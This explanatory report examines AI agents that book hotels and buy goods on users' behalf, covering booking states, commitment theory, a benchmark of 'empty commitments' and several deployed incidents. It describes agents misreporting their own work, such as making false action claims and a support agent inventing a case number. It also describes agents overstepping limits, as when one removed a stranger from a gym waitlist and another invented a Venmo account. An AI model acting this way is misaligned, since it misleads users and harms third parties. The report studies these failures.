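# Commitments AI agents make on users' behalf when fulfilment depends on third parties

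## What happens between a request to an AI agent and a confirmed booking?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that acts through tools and reports back to a person. Its tools might include a web browser, a payment service or a connection to a hotel chain's reservation system. By late 2026, consumers in the United States could ask agents to reserve hotel rooms, buy concert tickets and order goods from shops. Each of these tasks depends on a third party to deliver. An agent can send a hotel an order for a room, but only the hotel can supply the room, and it may refuse, make a mistake or cancel later.

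When an agent tells someone "your hotel is booked", it is reporting the actions of a business it does not control. Often it is also making a commitment, which is an undertaking by one party to another that something will happen, perhaps under a condition or by a certain time. Whether the report is true depends on how far the order has progressed, which is harder to tell from inside a chat than one might expect.

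### Who takes part

Five roles recur in these transactions, though one company may fill several of them. The user is the person the agent acts for or speaks to. The deployer is the business that offers the agent to users, and the model developer is the company that trained the agent's underlying language model. The supplier is the third party that must provide the product or service, such as a hotel, an airline, a shop or sometimes another agent. The payment provider moves the money.

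Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is a fairly simple case. It runs on Meta's own model, so Meta is both deployer and developer. The payment company Stripe provides its wallet, Link. Muse pays with a method the user has saved at the more than one million businesses that accept Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card limited to the purchase the user approved. The hotel or shop may have no arrangement with Meta.

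Google divides the work differently in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. A user can choose a hotel, pick a room type, read the cancellation policy and pay with Google Pay without leaving Google's pages. The hotel or booking platform is still the merchant of record (the business that takes the payment and appears on the card statement) and handles customer service, as Byers (2026) explained at the launch in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*. A guest who arrives to find no room has to call the hotel or a platform such as Expedia. Byers, a product manager at Google, told the trade publication PhocusWire that this division holds for now and could change.

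It also matters whether an agent acts for the consumer or for a business. Muse acts for the consumer, carrying the user's wishes to businesses and bringing back their answers. Meta also sells an agent that acts for businesses, the Meta Business Agent, which answers customers' questions, books appointments and closes sales. More than one million businesses already use it on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to WhatsApp Business. If a hotel's agent promises a late check-in, the hotel can instruct its own night porter to honour it, whereas Muse can only pass on what the hotel has told it. A business's agent does not have this advantage when it makes promises about someone else's work, as when a shop's agent promises that a courier will arrive on Thursday.

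Some products fall between the two. An online travel agency's assistant looks for rooms on the traveller's instructions, but the agency that deploys it also sells those rooms. *AI Concierge Services*, a blog post on booking errors by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the terms of use may deny that the assistant is anyone's agent, and that such labels may not settle whether it is one. Who is legally responsible for what an agent says is a separate question.

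### One trip and seven states

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a weekend trip with a flight out on Friday, two nights in a hotel and a ticket for a concert on Saturday evening. This one-sentence request involves at least three suppliers. Companies now advertise agents that handle similar requests. *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Booking.com's assistant, Lola, can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

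The three parts of the trip may progress at different speeds and in different ways. An agent might complete the hotel booking itself, give the user a link for the flight, and wait in a queue for the concert ticket. Each part can be in one of seven named states.

| State | What has happened | Evidence the agent could have |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The user has asked, and perhaps the agent has sent an order, but the supplier has not accepted it | The user's message, or a reply that the order is pending |
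| Held | The supplier has set something aside for a time; the hold lapses or the user can release it without charge | A hold reference and an expiry time |
| Confirmed | The supplier has accepted the order | A booking reference that the user or agent can look up |
| Paid | The merchant of record has taken the user's money | A receipt or a charge on the card |
| Fulfilled | The supplier has performed: the user has slept in the room | Usually nothing, unless someone reports it |
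| Definitely failed | The supplier did not perform the requested action | A clear refusal, such as "sold out" |
| Unknown | The supplier may or may not have acted | None either way |

The stages in these rows don't always happen in order. A guest who pays at the front desk has a confirmed room for weeks before paying for it. With a prepaid rate, the user's card can be charged while the hotel's acceptance is still pending.

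### Following the hotel booking

An agent starts with only the user's words, which may not be enough to identify the right booking. In a hypothetical case from Morgan Lewis, a traveller flying to Rome asks for a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples, and the agent books a nonrefundable one in Naples, Florida. Even if the hotel accepts the order, the card payment goes through and the confirmation is genuine, the traveller has a room on the wrong continent.

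Next the agent searches. It may read ordinary web pages, or it may query a supplier's system for live information through a connection such as the Model Context Protocol, a standard that The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026) describes for hoteliers. A live query gives fresher answers, but they can still go out of date. If it shows one room left at $180 a night, another guest may take the room or the rate may rise while the user decides. The $180 may also exclude taxes and a resort fee. The search gives the agent evidence that a room was on offer at a certain moment, but the hotel has not agreed to anything.

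To book the room, the agent makes a tool call, in which the language model writes a structured request (this hotel, these dates, two guests, this rate) and the software around the model sends it to the reservation system. The agent can also operate a browser and fill in the hotel's form as a person would. Vayo, an agent from Booking.com's parent company Booking Holdings, can do either, according to the Taiwanese report 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026). If a supplier does not accept bookings from third parties, Vayo sends the user to the supplier's own site to pay.

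An agent's call to a booking tool can fail before anything reaches the hotel. For Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), journalists connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT and then asked for travel help. ChatGPT initially said that it could not use the apps. Each one worked after more prompting, and Anthropic's Claude had little trouble with the same kind of connection. These few tests, run in mid-2026, don't show how often the problem happens now. They do show that an agent may not use a tool it is connected to, which a user who sees "connected" on the screen could easily miss.

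Many deployers also check the actions a model chooses before carrying them out. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system in Muse called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives purchases as an example of an action that needs approval. An order can therefore be held in the deployer's own system, waiting for the user's approval, while the user believes the agent is dealing with the hotel.

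The supplier may then accept the request, refuse it, offer the room at a new price, acknowledge the order and leave it pending, or not reply at all. After a refusal, the agent can look elsewhere. But if the connection drops after the request has gone out, the agent cannot tell whether the hotel never received it or made the booking and sent a confirmation that got lost. A second attempt could secure the room or leave the user with two. Duplicate reservations are among the errors that Morgan Lewis advises companies to provide for in their contracts.

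The bank may also stop the booking by rejecting the card, or it may approve the amount now and let the hotel collect it at check-in. A successful charge shows only that the merchant of record took the money, and that merchant may be a booking platform that has not yet secured the room. The charge also doesn't show that the agent bought the right thing. An identity-security executive warns in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat a purchase by an agent as one the user authorised.

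The best evidence of a booking available before the trip is a confirmation from the supplier, such as a booking reference that somebody can look up in the hotel's own records. Morgan Lewis notes that the terms of use for these services may state that no reservation is final until a separate confirmation arrives. Under such terms, an assurance in the chat does not count as confirmation. If the agent books through a platform, the reference may be the platform's rather than the hotel's. A platform reference shows that the platform has a record of the order, but the hotel's record may be delayed or missing.

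Even after a hotel has genuinely confirmed a booking, the user may not get the room. Hotels sometimes accept more reservations than they have rooms because they expect some guests not to turn up, and they send someone away if everyone does. A burst pipe can close a floor, or the hotel may cancel in an email that the agent never reads. The booking is complete only when the user has had the room, which may be weeks after the agent said that all was settled.

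### What "booked" can mean

In ordinary speech, "booked" covers the first four rows of the table. An agent might use the word when it has submitted a form and the hotel has replied only that it will be in touch, when a room is on hold until noon tomorrow, when a room is confirmed and the guest will pay on arrival, or when a room is prepaid. People use the word just as loosely, but this does little harm between them because the listener can ask what happened and the speaker usually remembers. With an agent, the user often has only the message. Status fields in newer commerce protocols can distinguish these states, but that helps only if the wording the user reads distinguishes them too.

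*Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026), an article on the French news site 24matins, says that assistants sometimes show a reservation as confirmed while it is still pending. The article offers no source or example, so it is weak evidence that the problem is common. But if an agent says "your hotel is booked" when the hotel is only holding a room until noon, a user who then buys a nonrefundable flight unknowingly risks having a flight and no room.

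### Which agents can buy, and who uses them

The number of consumer agents that can complete a purchase grew quickly in the second half of 2026. On August 27, Google began to roll out hotel booking in AI Mode, in English and only in the United States, with ten partners including Marriott, Hilton and Expedia. Meta's Muse launched on September 8, also in the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Booking.com's Lola appeared at the end of September. Vayo, backed by $100 million, opened on October 14 as an invitation-only test for American travellers and planned to open to everyone in the first half of 2027, according to 商傳媒's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026). On November 17, Vayo (2026) announced that it could book every part of a trip. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can buy goods with a user's permission, and Kantra (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust Muse,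 its new AI agent*, names Gemini Spark and ChatGPT's agent mode as further rivals.

Many similar assistants don't complete the purchase. Accor's app inside ChatGPT shows rooms and rates, then sends the guest to Accor's own site to book. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* that Radisson and Motel 6 launched ChatGPT apps in July that also leave out payment. In March 2026, OpenAI removed Instant Checkout, which let shoppers pay merchants from within ChatGPT, after what Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) calls lackluster results.

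Flights are the hardest part of the weekend trip to hand over to an agent. AI Mode will compare fares, but the user still buys the ticket from the airline or a booking site. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, attributes this more to airline distribution economics, fraud controls and complicated fares than to weaknesses in the models. Some suppliers refuse to deal with agents. United Airlines has banned them from booking flights for customers, according to Stoltz (2026), in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, and the restaurant service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them.

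Use of AI agents for booking still looks small, although nobody seems to have measured it well. Booking Holdings told investors in mid-2026 that it could trace less than 1% of its room nights to AI tools such as ChatGPT. Wahi objects in *Booking.com Says AI Isn't a Threat Yet* that this figure misses travellers who choose a hotel with an AI tool and then book directly with the hotel. The figure also predates Muse, Lola and Vayo, and it includes people who arrived from an AI tool but made the booking themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often agents book. Demand may be limited too. Accenture research cited by Constantin found that only 9% of people want AI to make purchases for them.

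## Can an agent promise what a third party must do?

When an agent tells a user "you'll have a room on Friday", it promises something that only a hotel can provide. People often make promises like this. A builder promises that the electrician will come on Tuesday, and the customer rarely asks what the builder could do if the electrician didn't come. The agent's promise to the user doesn't oblige the hotel to do anything, but the agent can take on an obligation of its own about what the hotel does. How strong that obligation is depends on exactly what the agent commits to.

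### What a promise requires

Much of the theory starts from the philosopher John Searle's work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering and asserting. Searle described a promise as an "undertaking of an obligation by the speaker to do something". A course page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University paraphrases the rule as requiring the speaker to name an act that the speaker will do in the future. "The hotel will keep your room" doesn't meet this requirement, because keeping the room is the hotel's act. A listener can still take it as a promise by hearing it as "I'll see to it that the hotel keeps your room".

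The speaker must also be able to do what the promise describes. A human travel agent who knows the hotel's manager may well be able to make sure the hotel keeps a room, but a chatbot with no connection to the hotel can't. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes this condition from Searle and uses it to test language models.

A promise that is impossible to keep may still be a promise. Searle set out his conditions for promising in *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), but he allowed that a speech act can fail to meet a condition and still take place, though defectively. Someone who promises to lend a friend a car, not knowing that a thief took it an hour ago, has plausibly still made a promise. So a deployer can't show that its agent promised nothing merely by showing that the agent could never have done what it said it would do.

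### Whether a machine can promise at all

One might object that a speaker must mean something by the words to make a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep and so promises nothing. A language model that writes "I'll book your hotel" may be more like the sleeper than like a travel agent.

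Searle's own theory gives the objection less support than it seems to. Liars make promises they don't intend to keep, and we still hold them to their word. According to Sacramento State's summary, *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, Searle therefore amended his account so that the speaker need only accept responsibility for intending to do the act. This makes the speaker's actual intentions less important, but it doesn't completely answer the objection, because accepting responsibility also seems to require a mind.

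Computer scientists who design systems of interacting agents went further and defined commitment without reference to mental states. Munindar Singh recalls in *Commitments for MAS* that he separated psychological commitment, which is internal to one agent, from social commitment, which one party owes to another. Software from competing companies has to deal with social commitments, because neither side can inspect the other's reasoning. This shows that a workable notion of commitment doesn't need intentions. But leaving them out is a design choice, and a philosopher could fairly reply that the engineers are using the word "commitment" for something else.

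The better reply is that users rely on what agents tell them. Suppose an agent tells a traveller "I'll book your hotel tonight", and the traveller stops looking for rooms and buys a nonrefundable flight. If no booking follows, the traveller loses the same amount whether or not the model meant anything. People don't rely on what a sleeper mumbles, but a deployer offers its agent to users so that they will act on its replies. The objection may show that the model itself owes nothing, but not that nobody does. Whether the deployer is legally bound is a separate question. In what follows, "the agent promises" means only that the agent produces words a reasonable user would take as a promise.

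### Who owes what to whom

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) divides a commitment into four parts: the debtor, who owes something; the creditor, to whom it is owed; the discharge condition, which must come true; and the context group, the social setting whose rules apply and which settles disputes. If an agent promises a user a room on Friday, the agent is the debtor, the user is the creditor, and the discharge condition is that the user has a room on Friday. The context might be the service's terms and the law behind them.

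Later work often adds a condition. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means the debtor will bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. "If you approve the charge, I'll order the room" becomes C(agent, user, the user approves the charge, the agent orders the room), so the agent doesn't have to order the room until the user approves the charge.

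Singh insists that whether a debtor has kept a commitment depends on facts in the world, unless the commitment is about someone's beliefs. He contrasts a commitment to make the sky green with a commitment to make it look green to the creditor. By this standard, an agent that commits to booking a hotel has not kept its commitment if the user believes the hotel is booked when it isn't.

The most important rule for bookings is that, unless the speaker has authority over the hearer, "one cannot directly commit somebody else" (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002). The rule comes from *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, which defines each type of message by the commitments it creates, so that messages between agents from different makers would have fixed meanings. A request creates only a precommitment, which the hearer can accept or reject and which lapses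 after a set time.

Suppose the agent asks a hotel for two nights at $180 and offers to pay $360. Fornara and Colombetti call this a proposal, which combines a request (provide the room if you receive the money) with a promise (the money will come if you agree). The hotel owes nothing until it accepts. It then owes the room on condition of payment, and the buyer owes the money. Payment makes the hotel's commitment unconditional, and the hotel then either fulfils it or violates it. If the hotel refuses the proposal, neither side owes anything. What the agent tells the user in the meantime doesn't change any of this.

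Fornara and Colombetti built this rule into their definitions rather than deriving it. Still, it is hard to see how a market could work if any stranger could commit a hotel to something. Singh's scheme has a similar restriction. A debtor can't transfer a commitment on its own, because the new debtor or the context group has to make the transfer. The exception for authority also fits the earlier late check-in example, where the hotel's own agent can promise a late check-in but a traveller's agent can only request one.

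The model relies on a "notifier" that marks each statement as true or false once the facts are known. In a real booking, a traveller's agent has no notifier, so a hotel can accept an order without the agent ever learning of it.

In the same model, an assertion also creates a commitment, making the speaker answerable to the hearer for its truth. An agent that says "the hotel will hold your room until midnight" therefore becomes the debtor for a fact that the hotel controls, but it doesn't bind the hotel. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* separates commitments to a claim, such as "It's booked," from commitments to bring something about, such as "I'll book it." If the hotel refuses the booking, "It's booked" was false when the agent said it, but an agent that said "I'll book it" can still try another hotel.

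### Four things an agent might undertake

Contract lawyers distinguish promises to achieve a result from promises to make an effort. Under the model principles for international commercial contracts published by UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body, a party that owes a specific result must achieve it, while a party that owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. The principles were written for commercial contracts, but the distinction also works well for an agent booking a consumer's trip. If the agent searches properly and finds every suitable hotel full, it has kept a promise to try to book a room but broken a promise to get one.

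People often promise best efforts when a third party decides the outcome. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings* gives the example of obtaining clearance from an antitrust authority. A company can file the papers and follow up with officials, but the authority decides whether to grant clearance, much as a hotel decides whether to accept an order from an agent.

It isn't always clear whether someone has taken on a duty to achieve a result or only to use best efforts. The factors UNIDROIT lists include the wording, the price and other terms, the usual risk of failure, and the other party's influence over performance. Buying a ticket for a concert that may sell out within minutes looks like a matter of best efforts, especially if the user has to approve the payment before the agent can buy. Booking a room in a half-empty hotel looks more like a duty to achieve a result. A $100 monthly subscription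 might suggest a stricter duty than a free service would. In a chat, wording is the factor an agent can most easily control.

A promise to report back is different, because the agent does the reporting itself. An agent that says "I'll tell you by six whether the hotel has confirmed" can keep that promise even if the hotel refuses, as long as it passes on the refusal by six. The agent does have to be running at six and able to reach the user.

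The strongest undertaking is to answer for what the hotel does, which French law calls a *porte-fort* promise. Under article 1203 of the Civil Code, people acting in their own name can bind only themselves, but article 1204 allows a person to promise that a third party will do something. If the third party does it, the promisor owes nothing more; otherwise, a court may order the promisor to pay damages. An English translation published by the French Ministry of Justice renders this kind of promise as "standing surety", and the translators note that the common law has no exact equivalent.

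A contract law course from L'Université Numérique presents *porte-fort* as an exception to article 1203, although the promise still doesn't bind the third party. A French ruling quoted in course material from Panthéon-Sorbonne describes it as the promisor's autonomous undertaking to obtain the third party's commitment. The case concerned a promise that a property company would take on the repayment of certain loans, but the company never ratified the promise. This agrees with Fornara and Colombetti's view that one party can be the debtor for another's act without making that other party a debtor.

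The table applies the four undertakings to a case where a hotel accepts the booking, then turns the guest away on Friday night because it is overbooked.

| Undertaking | Example | After the hotel turns the guest away |
|---|---|---|
| To try | "I'll try to get you a room for Friday" | Kept, if the agent made a reasonable effort |
| To achieve a result | "You'll have a room on Friday" | Broken, unless the agent finds another room that night |
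| To report back | "I'll tell you by six whether the hotel has confirmed" | Kept, if the agent passed on the confirmation by six |
| To answer for the hotel | "This hotel will honour your booking, and we'll compensate you if it doesn't" | The promisor owes compensation |

The second and fourth promises are similar but allow different remedies. An agent that promised a room can use any suitable hotel, while an agent that guaranteed a particular hotel has promised what that hotel will do. The fourth promise is also worth little unless someone can compensate the user if the hotel breaks it. A language model has no money, so in practice the deployer would have to pay.

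### Promises that nothing can carry out

Even the modest promises in the table assume that the agent can do its own part. That assumption fails for what Tang and colleagues call "empty commitments", which are promises to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent hands back control, including any tool calls. Many chat agents then stop until the user writes again. If such an agent says "I'll check tonight whether the hotel has confirmed", it has already failed. With an ordinary broken promise, people would have to wait until tonight to find out.

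Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons a promise can be empty. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it says "I'll email you the confirmation" but can't send email. In a temporal failure, the agent won't be running at the time and has no scheduler to restart it. In an agentive failure, someone else has to act and the agent has no way to delegate, as when it says "the front desk will call you back" but can't contact the front desk. Promises that depend only on the user's next message, such as "once you send the dates, I'll look for rooms", don't count as empty, because the agent will run again when that message arrives.

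Even when an agent has the right tool, a feasible promise is anchored only if the agent calls a tool that puts the promise into effect in the same turn, for instance by scheduling tonight's check. If the agent promises the check and schedules nothing, the promise is unanchored. If it says "Done, I've scheduled a check" without having done so, it makes a false action claim. The test for anchoring requires only a call to a suitable tool, whatever the details, so a check scheduled for the wrong night would pass.

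Anchoring also gives less assurance when the other party is an outside supplier. In the experiment, the agent could delegate by filing a ticket with a human support team, and the researchers stipulated that the team would act on it. A hotel makes no such guarantee. A tool call that sends it an order creates a precommitment, but whether the guest will have the room still depends on the hotel accepting the order. Anchoring is therefore necessary for a promise of the room but doesn't make that promise safe.

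### How often models make empty promises

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise of later action. Of these, 93 were for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each were for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering a fact for next time. None of these categories covers purchases, though waiting for a hotel's confirmation is close to monitoring. They used templates for 153 requests because none from real chat logs survived review. The rest came from voice-assistant commands and customer support.

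The researchers gave each request to the models in five setups. The first had no tools. The second had basic tools, such as a clock and a document search, that did not let an agent act later. The other three each added one tool to the basic set, either a scheduler, a memory or a ticketing tool. In half of the conditions, the prompt also stated what the agent could do after the turn ended. Each model played both a general assistant and a support agent for a fictional utility company.

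Four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, produced 23,440 replies in all. As general assistants with no tools and no description of their situation, they made empty commitments in 37.2% of replies and false action claims in 8.7%, a combined failure rate of 45.9%. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. In another 41.2% of replies across the four models, they openly declined or told the user how to get the result themselves, so they were capable of the honest answer.

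The rate fell to 32.8% with basic tools and 14.8% with a scheduler. But each tool removed only the failures it addressed, so models with a scheduler still promised to send emails or remember things. They also failed to call the scheduler for some promises it could have carried out (7.6%, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a detail such as the time).

The support role comes closest in the study to promising on a third party's behalf. Without tools, support agents failed in 30.6% of replies, less often than general assistants. But 27.3% of the promises they made on their own initiative were empty because a colleague or team would have had to act, compared with 1.3% for general assistants. A model playing a company's representative apparently picks up the habit of saying "someone will call you back". This type of failure disappeared when support agents had a ticketing tool.

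GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model tested separately as an example of a frontier model, did far better. With no tools and no stated facts, it failed in 4.4% of replies, and it made no false action claims in 5,860 replies across all conditions. It mostly declined openly or asked a question first. When it had a scheduler, it failed to call it for 1.2% of its feasible promises, but the 95% interval is 0 to 4%, so there is only weak evidence that the problem persists in frontier models.

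The exact rates should be treated with care for two reasons. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every reply, including its own, and the automatic checker flags too much. In a sample where it had marked half the replies as containing a promise or false claim, human annotators agreed with 69% of its failure verdicts. Its typical mistake was to label a reply empty when the humans saw an honest refusal or a question. It caught 92% of the failures that the humans found. Tang and colleagues calculate that the small models without tools would still fail in at least 31.5% of replies even if every disputed verdict was wrong.

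Every request in the benchmark is for something to be done later, but most ordinary chats contain no such request. The researchers also examined about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024 by versions of ChatGPT's models that had no tools. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated 0.39 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. Neither number is the rate for today's booking agents. They receive many more requests about the future than chatbots did in 2023, but many presumably run on much stronger models than the four small models.

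### Three ways to prevent them

The simplest fix Tang and colleagues tried was to state the facts in the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. The second was a "capability card", which added instructions to either call the right tool immediately or say plainly that the agent can't do the task. In the third, the checker read each finished reply, and the same model rewrote any reply the checker flagged. Each fix could lead to over-refusal, in which a model declines something it could have done.

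| Fix | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

These figures are for the four small models as general assistants. Stating the facts helped a good deal when the agent could do nothing later, because the models then declined more often. It made almost no difference when the agent had a scheduler, because telling a model that it stops after the turn doesn't make it schedule anything. The card helped more, but it also led models to turn down reminders they could have set.

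Rewriting looks best, although the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, which may inflate its score. It also needs an extra check on every reply, and it caused more over-refusal with the memory tool (5 points) than with the scheduler. More importantly, rewriting can't add a missing tool call. Suppose an agent with a scheduler promises to check on the hotel tonight but schedules nothing. The traveller learns from the rewritten reply that no check will happen. That is better than relying on a check that never comes, but the agent could have scheduled it.

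## What has gone wrong with deployed agents?

Tang and colleagues found that models made empty promises in response to prepared requests. Agents in real use have made similar promises, and have also failed in ways that a test of wording can't detect. In the six cases below, from 2025 and 2026, agents failed mainly by relying on stale or mistaken data, inventing facts, making promises they had no means of keeping, or harming someone else while pursuing the user's goal. Several cases involve more than one of these failures. In some, fulfilment depended on the deployer or the user rather than an outside supplier, but an agent booking a hotel could make the same mistakes.

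### Orders for goods the shop didn't have

Amazon's Buy for Me, which began rolling out in April 2025 according to GeekWire, lets a shopper buy from another company's website without leaving Amazon's app. Amazon shows the product among its own search results, labelled as coming from another brand. If the shopper presses the Buy for Me button, an AI system sends the shopper's encrypted payment and delivery details to the other company's site, and that company then has to supply the goods.

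Some of the shops had never agreed to take part. Angie Chua, who runs the Californian stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, discovered the program in late December 2025 when she received strange orders from an Amazon email address, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). Many were for products that were out of stock or no longer sold. She cancelled several and refunded the buyers.

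Amazon says it takes descriptions, pictures and prices from the shops' own sites and refreshes them regularly. This information can still go out of date between refreshes, which probably explains the orders for sold-out goods. It is less clear how Chua's store could accept an order for something she had removed, and Modern Retail doesn't explain this. But the orders did reach her account with Shopify, the company whose software runs her store, so the shoppers may well have had genuine order numbers for goods that didn't exist. This counts against the view that a supplier's reference is the best evidence of a booking, because a small shop's software can accept an order before anyone at the shop has looked at it.

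Other errors involved the wrong product, not stale data. Amazon's listing for one of Chua's vinyl stickers showed a pair of pants, which she has never sold. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery supplier in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball that it doesn't sell, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Some brands also said they had received orders for a different or cheaper item than the one the customer chose on Amazon, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s “Buy for Me” Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers*. To prevent this, the agent would have to compare the item in the basket with the one the shopper picked, since refreshing the data more often wouldn't help.

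The shops noticed the problem and did most of the correcting. The orders often came through proxy email addresses, which made the buyers harder to contact. Amanda Stewart of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids had received about 16 orders since November and filled some of them before she realised where they came from. She then began cancelling all of them because she had never agreed to sell through Amazon, so some shoppers may have lost orders for goods she had in stock.

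Amazon told Modern Retail that it had received positive feedback on the program and that it promptly removed any business that asked by email to leave. Chua asked to leave but later found incomplete listings of her products. Amazon holds other companies' shopping agents to a stricter standard, saying they should "respect service provider decisions" about whether to participate.

### A wrong price, confirmed

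In 2026 the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription costing $66 for 48 rolls would soon cost $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, so the email announced a price rise of about 111% per roll instead of about 5%.

When the customer questioned the increase, an AI agent replied as the company's "Customer Happiness Team", apologised for the "unclear messaging" and confirmed the wrong price. The news site SmartCompany broke the story. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the company said it had immediately shut the agent down, sent the customer a correction and dealt with the root cause.

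"Lying" seems too strong for this. A person or other software at the company had made the original mistake, and Mitchell doesn't say what the agent consulted before it answered. If it consulted only the email, it had nothing independent to check the typo against. The company's co-founder had told customers that prices would go up by "a few dollars", which was better evidence. An agent handling the weekend trip could make the same mistake if the user asked whether the $180 room rate included the resort fee and the agent only reread the listing that had prompted the question. It would need to check a separate record, such as the hotel's own rate terms, or ask someone at the hotel.

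In August, the bank Revolut's automated support agent reportedly told certain subscribers that they would have to pay an early termination fee, which Revolut had waived for them after changing their plan. Subscription Insider's *Revolut AI Misfires as Subscribers Try to Downgrade After Plan Change*, which draws on City AM and the Financial Times, describes one documented exchange in which the agent quoted a fee of £55. The agent most likely relied on the usual rule and had no record of the exception. A customer who believed the answer might have kept paying for the plan without ever learning that they could leave for free.

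### A case number with no case behind it

Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name to get paid. He spent days exchanging messages with Facebook's AI support agent. When he asked whether it was really passing his problem on, it replied "I'm actually escalating it", told him to expect a response soon from a human agent and gave him a case number. Meta's support staff would then have had to follow up on the case.

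Fisk Bennett then asked the agent whether it had made up the ticket. "Yeah, kinda," it answered, and said it had generated a fake case ID "to play along". KIRO 7, the Seattle television station that first reported the story, asked Meta for comment three times over ten days and got no answer by its deadline. The name change went through about a month after the trouble began, while the station was interviewing Fisk Bennett. He also filed a complaint with the state attorney general.

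In Tang and colleagues' terms, "I'm actually escalating it" was a false action claim if no ticket existed, and the promised reply from a human was an empty commitment if the agent had no way to reach one. Mitchell states that the agent couldn't escalate anything, but doesn't say how anyone established this. The agent's confession is weaker evidence than it looks because Fisk Bennett had asked a leading question, and a language model that tends to agree with people may admit to something it didn't do. The month without a fix is consistent with the confession, but also with a real ticket that nobody read.

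Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that the behaviour didn't surprise her. She said developers build chatbots to satisfy people, so a made-up ticket number that satisfies someone counts as a success. This explains why a model might invent a number, but not why Meta's software didn't block it. A deployer can generate case numbers in its ticketing system and block any reply containing a number that isn't in the system.

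### A shopkeeper that promised too much

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs looked for failures of this kind by putting one of Anthropic's Claude models, called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius took requests from staff, found products and set prices, but it depended on wholesalers to supply the goods and on people to carry them in and stack the shelves.

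Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the project's first phase, its shopkeeping agent Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an over-optimistic delivery time. Claudius could have looked further before answering, since its tools included web search, as Willison's blog post *Project Vend* points out. It also made promises it had no means of keeping. *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Claudius made up an account on the payment app Venmo and insisted that it could deliver products in person.

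For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, a web browser for checking prices and delivery information, and an instruction to check both before quoting. Its quoted prices tended to go up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes. This case is useful because, unlike the others, it shows what happened after someone changed how an agent made promises. The evidence is limited because the models and tools changed along with the instructions, and the report gives no figures for how often deliveries arrived on time.

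A second agent, Seymour Cash, was brought in as Claudius's chief executive but helped less. The number of discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic observes that they shared many blind spots. Deployers should expect the same problem when one copy of a model approves another's promises.

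Claudius also kept making offers it had no authority to make. When a member of staff reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In another exchange, Seymour Cash was ready to lock in a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions before it had exact quotes from the wholesalers. It cancelled the plan after a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

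Many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, and the models are now old, so the frequency of these mistakes is a poor guide to how often a travel agent running on a model from late 2026 would make them. But ordinary customers also push for discounts and early delivery, and an agent can make them a promise it can't keep even if they aren't trying to trick it.

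### A stranger's place on the waiting list

In August 2026, news outlets reported that an Australian man's agent had removed the first person on a gym's waiting list, on which the man was fourth. The man, whom reports call Andrew, had asked it to book fitness classes, and it also booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. He was using OpenClaw, separate software that can run on various companies' models, and he ran it on Claude, as The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains.

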